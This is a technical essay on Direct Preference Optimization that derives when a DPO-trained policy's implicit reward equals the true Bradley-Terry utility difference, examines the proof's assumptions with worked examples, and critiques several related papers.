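# When a DPO-Trained Policy's Implicit Reward Equals the True Utility Difference

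## Background: pairwise choices, utility and the reward implied by a policy

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairwise choices. For each of many prompts, a person picks one of two candidate answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones people picked. *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler replacement for a reinforcement-learning procedure that developers already used. Each choice records which answer a person preferred, but not by how much. However, comparing the model's probabilities before and after training gives a number for every answer, and under certain conditions the differences between these numbers equal the differences in whatever quality drove the choices.

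A prompt x is the text that a user sends, and a response y is a complete answer to it. A policy π is a language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with exactly y. Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, which means little unless compared with the probability that another model gives the same text. In DPO, that other model is the reference policy π_ref, the fixed model from which training starts, usually one already trained on example answers.

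A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response the annotator chose. The theory assumes that these choices depend on an unobserved utility U(x, y), a number that measures how good response y is for prompt x. "Reward" will mean any function of the same form that a method assumes or fits, whether or not it matches the utility.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) classes DPO as a form of preference fine-tuning. It lists preference fine-tuning alongside instruction fine-tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions at all, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers still use DPO. *Lecture 6* of the accompanying course names Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2, all from the second half of 2025, as models trained with DPO or a relative of it. Lambert says DPO leads to "a good/solid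 model, but not to the best model".

### The Bradley-Terry model

People are not consistent. Two annotators can disagree about the same pair, and one annotator can disagree with their own choice of last week. A theory of choices therefore has to turn a utility difference into a probability, and the usual tool is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that

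$$P(y_1 \text{ chosen over } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(U(x,y_1) - U(x,y_2)\big).$$

| Utility difference | Probability of choosing the better response | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.4 to 1 |

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), which is the inverse of the sigmoid. Someone who knew that people choose y₁ over y₂ 73.1% of the time could take the log-odds and get back a utility difference of 1. The frequency of yes-or-no choices can therefore carry information about the size of a utility difference. But the sigmoid flattens quickly. A difference of 5 gives a probability of 0.993 and a difference of 10 gives 0.99995, so this doubling moves the frequency by less than one percentage point.

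*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In its older form, each item has a positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its strength divided by the sum of the two. Taking logarithms of the strengths gives the version above.

Hamilton and colleagues collect many justifications for the Bradley-Terry model, including one from I. J. Good (1955). It assumes that odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A beats C at 6 to 1. Log-odds therefore add, which means each item must have a number such that the log-odds of one item beating another is the difference between their numbers, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The assumption restricts how people choose, and annotators may not satisfy it.

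The sigmoid is also only one possible link function, meaning a function that turns a utility difference into a choice probability. The Thurstone-Mosteller model uses the cumulative normal distribution instead. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually fit data about equally well, but they imply different utility differences for the same choice frequencies. Under the sigmoid, frequencies of 73.1% and 99.3% correspond to differences of 1 and 5, a ratio of five. Under the cumulative normal the ratio is about four, so the size inferred from a frequency depends on the link function.

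### From a reward to a policy and back

Before DPO, the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), had two stages after the initial fine-tuning. Developers fitted a separate reward model r(x, y) to the choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and then trained the policy to score well on it. The second stage maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

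averaged over prompts. The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only for responses like those it learned from, and because without it the policy may collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The positive constant β sets its price.

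This problem has an exact solution. Fold the KL term into the average, divide by β and flip the sign, and the task becomes to minimize the average under π of

$$\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log w(x,y), \qquad \text{with } w(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

This would itself be a KL divergence if the weights w were a probability distribution. They aren't, since they do not sum to one over all responses. Dividing each weight by their sum, Z(x) = Σ_y w(x, y), repairs that, at the cost of an extra term −log Z(x) that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide (Gibbs' inequality), so the best policy is the set of rescaled weights:

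$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by an exponential of that response's reward, then rescales. Rafailov and colleagues credit it to earlier work. It had limited practical use because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute.

Their own step was to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

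$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term is still there, but it is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference β log Z(x) cancels. The probability of a choice then depends on nothing except the policy and the reference policy, both of which a computer can evaluate. Put a trainable policy π_θ in place of π*, ask for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, and the result is the DPO loss, where y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one:

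$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w) - \beta\rho(y_l)\big)\big].$$

The symbol ρ(y) stands for log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), the log of the ratio of the trained policy's probability for y to the reference policy's. DPO uses no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the current policy has the pair in the wrong order.

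The quantity that appears twice inside the loss is the implicit reward:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The implicit reward is positive for a response that training made more probable and negative for one that training made less probable. The code in the appendix of Rafailov et al. computes it in one line. Any two language models and any β define such a number, however the models were produced, so any guarantee about utility has to come from how the policy was trained.

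Suppose, for example, that a prompt has only three possible responses, with utilities 0, 1 and 2, and that the policy is the exact optimum π* for those utilities.

| Response | Utility | Reference probability | Optimal probability, β = 1 | Implicit reward, β = 1 | Optimal probability, β = 0.5 | Implicit reward, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | −0.77 | 0.07 | −1.06 |
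| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.27 | −0.06 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 1.23 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

For both values of β, the differences in implicit reward equal the differences in utility, with B exceeding A by 1 and C exceeding B by 1. Each implicit reward is lower than the utility by β log Z(x), which is 0.77 or 1.06 here, depending on β. This term is an example of a prompt constant c(x), an amount added to the reward of every response to a prompt. Pairwise choices cannot reveal such a constant, so Rafailov and colleagues treat rewards that differ only by one as equivalent. With β = 1, the best response, C, is still less probable than B, because a response's probability depends on both its utility and its probability under the reference policy. Only a comparison with the reference policy separates the two.

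The example assumes the optimal policy. A real DPO run starts from labels, and we need a separate proof, with its own assumptions, to show that minimizing the loss leads to the same differences.

### Ordinal and cardinal information

Decision theorists distinguish ordinal utility, which records only the order of a person's preferences, from cardinal utility, which also records how far apart the options are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff describe that order as well as 0, 1 and 100 do. To learn how close Bangkok is to each of the other two, one can offer a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and find the chance of Cardiff at which the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If that chance is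 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on the utility scale. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so 0, 3/4, 1 and 1, 4, 5 express the same cardinal utility.

The Bradley-Terry model infers the distances between utilities from the randomness of people's choices, whereas the traveller's distances came from lotteries. This randomness also fixes the unit. If we double every utility, the model predicts that people will split 88 to 12 on a pair where it previously predicted 73 to 27. Only the constant added to all utilities for a given prompt remains free. A Bradley-Terry utility difference of 1 therefore means odds of 2.7 to 1, but it measures only how reliably people choose.

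Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that this quantity often isn't the one anyone wants. They prove that no algorithm given only ordinal comparisons can always find the model a developer would most prefer. Their proof uses two candidate models, one better on a first prompt and the other better on a second. Two developers can agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data would be identical, so any algorithm would give them both the same model, which would be the wrong one for one of them. Such trade-offs occur in practice. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run, the overall loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they began with.

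The theorem assumes that the better response always wins a comparison. Under Bradley-Terry, the winner is random and how often each response wins depends on the difference in utility, so the theorem might not apply to DPO. Whitfill and Slocum give two replies. The first is that preference datasets usually contain only one comparison of any given pair, and nobody can estimate a frequency from one observation. (A model can pool similar pairs, but then it has to pool them correctly.) The second, more fundamental reply is that correcting an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice might each win nearly 100% of comparisons. Bradley-Terry would then assign both corrections the same large utility difference, though one matters far more. This reply seems correct to the extent that "utility" means importance. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that DPO recovers the utility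 driving the choices, but it does limit what the recovered number can be used for.

Whitfill and Slocum also tested this. Five annotators stated how much they would pay for one response over the other, on more than 25,000 pairs. They then trained one policy with ordinary DPO and another to match its implicit reward differences directly to the stated payments. On held-out pairs, the mean squared error between implicit reward differences and stated payments was 55.92% lower for the second policy. Some of that gap may come from units, since only the second policy learned the payment scale, so the figure doesn't cleanly measure how much information the choices lacked.

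An easier remedy is to have annotators grade how strong each preference is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) fits a statistical model to these grades and predicts the strength of held-out preferences to within one grade about 85% of the time. However, the grades are only ordered, so the distance between neighbouring grades has to come from the model, as it does in Bradley-Terry.

### Where the size of the difference matters

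Ordering alone would be enough if all one wanted was to pick the better of two responses. The training itself needs more. From the formula for the optimal policy, the ratio between the probabilities of two responses changes by a factor of

$$\exp\left(\frac{U(x,y_1)-U(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

relative to the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. A utility difference of 1 thus means a factor of about 7 in the summarization setting and about 22,000 in the default one. (The larger factor is less wild than it sounds. If all of it came from one response of 200 tokens, each token would become about 5% more probable on average.) A method that got every order right but doubled a difference would square the factor, and the policy would end up much further from its reference than the utility warrants.

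People also reuse implicit rewards after training. An early example, *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), uses the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model for further preference tuning. The benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) uses implicit rewards to score responses alongside dedicated reward models, which requires both the trained policy and its reference model. On one set of scores, a DPO-trained Tulu 3 model with 8 billion parameters averaged 55.4, while the dedicated reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0. The benchmark's formula leaves out β, which doesn't affect rankings, but treating the scores as utility differences for a model trained with β = 0.1 would overstate those differences tenfold.

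Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so the implicit reward does too, and some researchers use its running total to judge individual steps in a chain of reasoning. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) objects that earlier versions of this method were trained on feedback about whole responses but used to judge parts of them. The total reward for a response can be right even when the rewards for its individual steps are wrong.

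Of the uses of implicit reward, data selection probably depends most on its size. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, compute the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one for every pair in a dataset, and keep the pairs where this gap is smallest. They reason that a small gap marks a close call, from which a new model has most to learn. Training on the selected 10% of the data beat training on all of it in more than 67.5% of their comparisons. Because the method ranks by the signed gap, it first selects pairs with a negative gap, where the implicit reward favours the response that the annotator rejected. Some of these pairs will be hard cases, and others will be mislabelled.

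## The proof of equality and what it assumes

If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and training reaches the lowest possible DPO loss, the difference between two responses' implicit rewards equals the difference between their utilities. Any use of the size of an implicit reward depends on this result. The proof is short, but it relies on assumptions that a real training run may not meet.

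### The proof

Suppose the preference data come from a fixed procedure that draws two responses, y₁ and y₂, for each prompt x, and an annotator who chooses y₁ with the Bradley-Terry probability p = σ(U(x, y₁) − U(x, y₂)).

The population loss is the DPO loss averaged over this whole process, as if labels never ran out. To find its minimum, start with a single pair and write d for the difference in implicit reward, r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂). The annotator chooses y₁ a share p of the time, and the loss is then −log σ(d). The rest of the time the annotator chooses y₂, and the loss is −log σ(−d). The average loss on this pair is therefore

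$$\ell(d) = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d), \qquad \text{with derivative } \ell'(d) = \sigma(d) - p.$$

Here σ(d) is the policy's prediction of how often people choose y₁. The derivative is negative when σ(d) is below p and positive when it is above p, so as d increases, the loss falls until σ(d) = p and then rises. The second derivative, σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), is positive everywhere, so this is the only minimum.

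But p is itself the sigmoid of the utility difference. The sigmoid is strictly increasing and never takes the same value twice, so σ(d) = σ(U(x, y₁) − U(x, y₂)) forces

$$\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2) = U(x,y_1) - U(x,y_2).$$

For a utility difference of 1, the average loss is 0.693 at d = 0, 0.582 at d = 1 and 0.665 at d = 2. Raising d above 1 increases the average loss because the worse response still wins 27% of the time, and the loss on each of those comparisons grows with d.

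The full population loss is an average of these terms, weighted by how often each pair comes up. Suppose some trainable policy has the right difference on every compared pair. That policy minimizes every term, so no policy can have a lower loss. Any other policy with the same loss must also have the right difference on every pair with positive weight, because an error on one pair would raise its term and no other term could fall below its own minimum to compensate.

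This covers only pairs that annotators actually compare. Suppose they compare y₁ with y₂ and y₂ with y₃, but never y₁ with y₃. Adding the two known differences gives

$$\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_3) = \big[U(x,y_1) - U(x,y_2)\big] + \big[U(x,y_2) - U(x,y_3)\big] = U(x,y_1) - U(x,y_3).$$

The same addition works along a chain of any length. If chains of comparisons link every response to some fixed response y₀, then for every y

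$$\hat r(x,y) = U(x,y) + c(x), \qquad \text{with } c(x) = \hat r(x,y_0) - U(x,y_0),$$

which completes the proof.

The equality follows from the loss and the labels alone. The proof doesn't use reinforcement learning, and it holds regardless of how good the reference policy is or how large β is. The KL-penalized objective explains why someone would want the resulting policy, but the proof doesn't depend on it.

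### Exactly one policy for each utility

The proof assumed that some policy's implicit reward difference equals the true utility difference on every pair of responses. Rafailov and colleagues explain why such a policy should exist, at least when nothing restricts the policy. They group all reward functions into classes whose members differ only by a term that depends on the prompt and not the response. Rewards in the same class predict the same choices and lead to the same optimal policy, because this term cancels in both cases.

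The DPO paper's main theorem assumes that β is positive and that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. Under those conditions, every class contains a reward of the form β log(π / π_ref) for some policy π. For any reward r in the class, subtracting β log Z(x), the term that cancelled in the derivation of the DPO loss, gives β log(π_r / π_ref), where π_r is the optimal policy for r. This new reward is still in the class. Z(x) must be finite, which any cap on response length ensures. DPO therefore loses no generality by replacing a separate reward model with a ratio of two policies.

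They also prove that each class contains only one such reward. Suppose the implicit rewards of two policies, π and π′, differed by f(x). Then π′(y | x) would equal π(y | x) times e^(f(x)/β) for every response. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so the factor must be 1 and f(x) must be zero.

If comparisons link all the responses to a prompt, the equality determines the prompt constant c(x) uniquely as −β log Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues interpret β log Z(x) as the "soft value" of the reference policy, a kind of average utility of its responses that gives extra weight to the best ones. The implicit reward of a response is its utility minus this average, so it measures how much better the response is than what the reference policy tended to produce.

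The DPO paper's lemma about choices derives choices from rewards. Reading utilities off a trained policy requires the reverse step, which involves inverting the sigmoid. The paper doesn't carry out this step for the trained policy. Instead, it cites existing consistency results for Bradley-Terry estimates, which hold "under suitable assumption of the preference data distribution".

### The reward-utility alignment lemma

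Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) state the equality as a result about DPO in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, where they call it "reward-utility alignment". They have a language model judge score chains of mathematical reasoning for correctness, efficiency and coherence, and they treat the combined score, which lies between 0 and 1, as the utility. Their lemma is that at the global minimum of the DPO loss, implicit reward differences equal utility differences for all pairs of chains, so the implicit reward is U(x, y) + c(x). As a corollary, the trained policy is proportional to the reference policy times e^(U/β).

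The conclusion is right under suitable assumptions, but the proof by Mohsin and colleagues has a gap. It assumes that the chain with the higher utility wins every time. The derivative of the loss is then σ(d) − 1, which is negative for every finite d, so the loss keeps falling as d grows and has no minimum at the utility difference or anywhere else. Mohsin and colleagues nevertheless assert that the predicted probabilities must match the true ones at the global minimum. Replacing the 1 with p, as in the proof above, closes the gap.

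This repair works only if the worse response sometimes wins, but it never does in the paper's data, because each training pair labels the higher-scoring chain as the winner. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the better chain would win at most 73% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. It would win 59% of the time at a gap of 0.35, the average in the pairs used to teach the choice of strategy. The lemma therefore doesn't cover the training run offered as evidence for it.

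The corollary's title is also stronger than the proof could justify. In the title, DPO "converges" to the utility-maximizing policy, but an argument about where the minimum lies can't establish that gradient descent reaches it.

### Where each assumption enters

| Assumption | What the proof uses it for | In the lemma of Mohsin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choices follow Bradley-Terry, with utility on the same scale | Setting p = σ(U(x, y₁) − U(x, y₂)), so that inverting the sigmoid returns the utility difference | Explicit |
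| The utility is realizable | Letting one policy minimize every pair's loss at once | Missing |
| Both policies give every response a positive probability | Keeping every implicit reward finite | Missing |
| Comparisons connect the responses to each prompt | Extending the equality from compared pairs to all pairs | Missing |
| Data are unlimited, with labels in both directions | Putting the true probability p in the loss instead of an observed frequency | Missing |
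| Training reaches a global minimum | Ruling out policies that miss some differences | Explicit |

"On the same scale" matters because the sigmoid has a built-in unit. If annotators chose with probability σ(kΔU), where ΔU is the utility difference and k measures how consistent they are, the same proof would show that the implicit reward difference equals kΔU. More consistent annotators would appear to have stronger preferences. The equality also requires computing the implicit reward with the β and reference policy used in training, since a different reference policy would change the differences in ways unrelated to the labels.

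Positive probability is the easiest assumption to satisfy. A language model normally gives every token a positive probability, so every response has one too. The assumption fails when software sets some probabilities to zero, for example by keeping only the most likely tokens at each step.

When the other assumptions hold only approximately, errors can add up along a chain of comparisons. If the implicit reward difference for each compared pair is off by up to 0.1, the difference between two responses five comparisons apart may be off by as much as 0.5. The possible error is therefore smaller in datasets with short chains. Many preference datasets contain a single pair of responses for each prompt, so the equality covers only that pair.

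Real datasets usually hold only one label per pair, so the assumption of unlimited data is partly an assumption about how well the policy generalizes across similar pairs.

No real run reaches an exact global minimum either, and the error this leaves in the implicit reward difference depends on the pair. On a single pair, the excess of the loss over its minimum is the KL divergence between the true choice probabilities and the predicted ones. If the true difference is 0 and the policy's implicit reward difference is 1, the excess loss is 0.12. If the true difference is 5 and the policy's is 4, the error is still one unit, but the excess is less than 0.005, about 25 times smaller. A run that stops 0.005 above the minimum could therefore be wrong by a whole unit on a lopsided pair, but by only about 0.2 on an evenly matched one.

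Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, give a general bound of this kind for a modified version of DPO. The typical error in the log-probability ratios grows at most like the square root of the excess loss divided by σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), taken at the most lopsided pair. That divisor is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.007 for a difference of 5. The bound requires that no choice be completely certain, because certainty would make the divisor zero.

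Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove a more pessimistic result in *Mind the Gap*: a model can have nearly minimal logistic loss and still fail to rank responses correctly. They consider families of scoring functions that always give some pairs of responses, such as near-synonyms, almost the same score, and they argue that neural networks are like this. If all the data compares one such pair and the same response always wins, a model that scores every response zero has almost the lowest loss in the family, because no other model in the family can separate the two responses by much. But the zero model ties the two responses instead of ranking the winner first, and Mohri and Zhong count a tie as an error.

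The theorem is correct as a worst case, but it seems to be a smaller problem for utility differences than for rankings. Under Bradley-Terry, a response that wins every time would need an infinite utility advantage, which no model in such a family could represent. If the utility belongs to the family, near-synonyms have nearly equal utilities. A policy that turned a true difference of 0.01 into −0.01 would reverse the order, but its error in the difference would be only 0.02. Exact minimization therefore matters a lot to someone who only needs the order of close pairs, while lopsided pairs are the bigger worry for someone who needs the sizes of differences.

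### A worked example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with utilities 1, 0 and −1. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the worst response is the most likely, and β is 0.5. DPO's training data records only which response people choose from each pair. Under Bradley-Terry, people choose A over B 73.1% of the time, B over C equally often, and A over C 88.1% of the time.

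At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and the policy predicts an even split on each pair. The loss is 0.693. At the minimum, the implicit reward differences must be the log-odds of the choices, which are 1 for A over B and 1 for B over C. Writing a, b and c for the trained policy's three probabilities, this means

$$0.5\log\frac{a}{0.2} - 0.5\log\frac{b}{0.3} = 1, \qquad 0.5\log\frac{b}{0.3} - 0.5\log\frac{c}{0.5} = 1.$$

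Solving these gives a/b = (2/3)e² ≈ 4.93 and b/c = (3/5)e² ≈ 4.43. Since the probabilities sum to one, they are now fixed.

| Response | Utility | Reference probability | Trained probability | Trained ÷ reference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.20 | 0.801 | 4.00 | 0.69 |
| B | 0 | 0.30 | 0.163 | 0.54 | −0.31 |
| C | −1 | 0.50 | 0.037 | 0.07 | −1.31 |

Both gaps are 1, as they should be. The equations did not use the comparison of A with C, but its log-odds of 2 match the gap between the implicit rewards of A and C. Without any comparisons involving C, the labels would have determined only the gap between A and B.

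If the three pairs come up equally often, the loss at this minimum is 0.510. It can't go lower, because individual choices are random even when the policy's choice probabilities are exactly right. A training loss well below such a minimum is therefore a bad sign for measuring utilities, because it means the policy has started to fit chance outcomes as if they were certain.

The implicit rewards depend on the reference policy. With reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 instead, the same choices would give implicit rewards of 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55. The gaps are still 1, but A's implicit reward has dropped from 0.69 to 0.45 because the reference policy was already more likely to give a good answer. For the same reason, implicit rewards can't be compared across prompts. If the two reference distributions belonged to two different prompts, A's implicit reward would differ by 0.24 even though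 A was equally good in both cases.

### A better response can stay less likely

The equality concerns implicit rewards, but what a user sees depends on the trained policy's probabilities. Recall that the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds between two responses by a factor that grows with their utility difference. The policy odds are therefore

$$\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;\exp\left(\frac{U(x,y_1) - U(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

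If the reference policy strongly favours the worse response, the factor may not be enough to overturn that.

Suppose the utility of y₁ is 1 higher than that of y₂, the reference policy's odds of y₁ over y₂ are 1 to 100, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies these odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises them to 0.074. The trained policy is therefore still about 13.5 times as likely to produce y₂, the worse response. At this β, y₁ would become more likely only if the utility difference exceeded β log 100, or about 2.3. If β were 0.1 instead, the policy would favour y₁ by about 220 to 1. The implicit reward difference is exactly 1 for both values of β.

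Mohsin and colleagues also derive this formula, in a remark on why the prompt constant is harmless, and conclude that the learned policy "correctly ranks chains within each problem by utility differences". This is true if chains are ranked by implicit reward, but not if they are ranked by probability, because the formula still includes the reference odds. A DPO-trained model can therefore contain an accurate measure of quality and still produce the worse answer most of the time. A user could instead generate several answers and keep the one with the highest implicit reward.

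### Are DPO and RLHF only conditionally equivalent?

Yang and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from the same arithmetic. According to their central theorem, DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if every pair in the dataset, with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} > -\frac{r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta},$$

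where r* is the true reward, which plays the part of the utility. If the reference policy is too hostile to a preferred response, they argue, DPO pursues an advantage relative to the reference policy and no longer pursues what people want.

Taking the logarithm of the policy-odds formula and requiring the odds to exceed 1 gives exactly this condition. It therefore holds when the RLHF-optimal policy gives the preferred response the higher probability, and it fails in the example with odds of 1 to 100, where −4.6 is below −2. The condition does not determine whether DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy.

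Their own equations suggest that the two methods do lead to the same policy. They write the RLHF optimum as

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \frac{r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

Moving the reference term to the left and multiplying by β shows that the implicit reward difference equals the reward difference. This holds whether or not the left-hand side is positive. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the substitution behind DPO works regardless of that sign, and they give DPO's optimum by the same formula. If comparisons connect the responses, two policies with the same log-odds on every compared pair are identical.

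The proof of the "only if" half of the theorem starts with the RLHF-optimal policy, shifts some probability from the rejected response to the preferred one, and shows that the DPO loss falls. But this calculation includes only labels in which the preferred response wins. Under Bradley-Terry, the other response wins a share 1 − p of the time, and the same shift raises the loss on those labels.

When the true reward difference is 1, consider a shift that raises the implicit reward difference from 1 to 1.5. The loss falls from 0.313 to 0.201 if we count only wins for the better response, but it rises from 0.582 to 0.605 if we count both outcomes in their true proportions, so the RLHF optimum was also the DPO optimum. The paper's calculation also never uses the assumption that the condition fails. If it were valid, it would apply when the condition holds too, and would contradict the other half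 of the theorem.

When a dataset contains only one label for each pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the implicit reward difference grows, which is why Yang and colleagues describe DPO's optimum as infinite. This happens whether the reference policy is good or bad. It also happens to the separate reward model in RLHF, which developers fit with the same logistic loss. Yang and colleagues, however, compare DPO trained on only one-sided labels with RLHF given the true reward.

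They do show that the policy often favours the response people reject. In a dataset of preferences over answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with β at 0.1, their condition failed for 45.5% of pairs. The average reward term on the right-hand side was only 0.20, while the reference log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.69. At this β, that term implies an average reward difference of 0.02, which under Bradley-Terry makes either response almost equally likely to be preferred, so the reward they used may not have been on the Bradley-Terry scale. But even on a larger scale, with a reward difference of 1 for every pair, the condition would still fail for more than a third of them if the log-odds are roughly normally distributed.

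Much of that spread probably comes from length. Adding 67 tokens, each with probability one half, lowers a response's log-probability by about 46. A negative log-odds may therefore mean only that people preferred the longer answer, which is little evidence about whether the reference policy is misaligned.

Yang and colleagues also argue that training may stall in an "undesirable" region while the loss keeps falling. Policies in this region favour the preferred response more than the reference policy did, but still give it the lower probability. Each training step has a weight of σ(−d), where d is the current implicit reward difference in favour of the recorded winner. As the policy improves on the reference, d grows and the weight shrinks. With β = 0.1 and reference log-odds of −46.7, which is one standard deviation in their data, the weight is 0.5 at the start and would be below 0.01 by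 the time the two responses became equally likely.

For one-sided labels this is a fair description. With labels in both directions, the average pull on d is p − σ(d), which fades only as d approaches the true utility difference. If that difference is 1 in the case above, the pull reaches zero at log-odds of −36.7. This is well inside the undesirable region, but it is also the RLHF optimum, so a policy that stops there has reached its target. The argument is stronger when the optimum lies beyond even odds, since a slow run might then end too early. But if the reference log-odds were −4.6, the average pull at even odds would still be about half its initial value, so training would have slowed without stalling. In either case, the worry is whether training reaches the global minimum, which the proof assumes and RLHF also needs.

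They also tested the idea by damaging the reference policy. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset, then trained on the remaining pairs with DPO or with their own method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO). On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model judges answers, DPO's length-adjusted win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%. CPO reached 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%, and fewer of its training pairs remained in the undesirable region. This is good evidence that CPO works better than DPO from a bad starting point. However, they ran no RLHF from the damaged references, and the RLHF optimum also inherits the reference policy's faults, so the results aren't evidence that DPO departs from RLHF.

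CPO achieves this by subtracting a margin from the implicit reward difference inside the DPO loss, which forces the policy to favour the recorded winner by more. According to the paper's equations for the optimum, the implicit reward difference then equals the true reward difference plus the margin. The margin varies from pair to pair and is largest for responses to which the reference policy assigns low probability. A developer who wants the model to produce preferred answers may find this worthwhile, but the trained policy's implicit reward no longer measures the utility.

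## Too few comparisons and one-sided labels

The proof requires comparisons that link the responses to a prompt, and labels that sometimes favour the worse response. Many datasets have neither. To isolate the problems that come from the data, suppose that people choose according to Bradley-Terry and that the policy is a table with one adjustable number per response, so that it can reach any set of probabilities.

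### Comparisons that leave a gap

The responses to a prompt can be treated as nodes in a graph, with an edge between any two that annotators compared. The proof finds the utility difference between two responses by adding up the differences along a path of edges. If no path connects two parts of the graph, the labels don't determine the utility offset between them.

Take four responses with utilities 1, 0, 3 and 2. Annotators compare 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, any number of times, and make no other comparisons. With β = 1 and a reference probability of 0.25 for each response, all three of these policies reach the lowest possible loss, 0.582:

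| Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Implicit reward of 1 minus that of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.087 | 0.032 | 0.644 | 0.237 | −2.0 |
| 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.0 |
| 0.658 | 0.242 | 0.073 | 0.027 | 2.2 |

Every row has the correct difference of 1 within each pair, but only the top row has the correct difference of −2 between responses 1 and 3. The bottom row reverses their order. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, note that no amount of data can resolve a ranking across such a split. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) makes the same point with the older form of the model, where doubling every strength in one group adds 0.69 to each utility in that group and leaves the likelihood unchanged.

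In practice, the starting point determines which row training reaches. Each gradient step on the table raises one response's number by the same amount as it lowers the other's, so each pair's average stays the same, and training from the reference policy ends at the middle row, where the offset is zero. No annotator judged the two pairs to be equally good, even though the zero offset makes it look that way.

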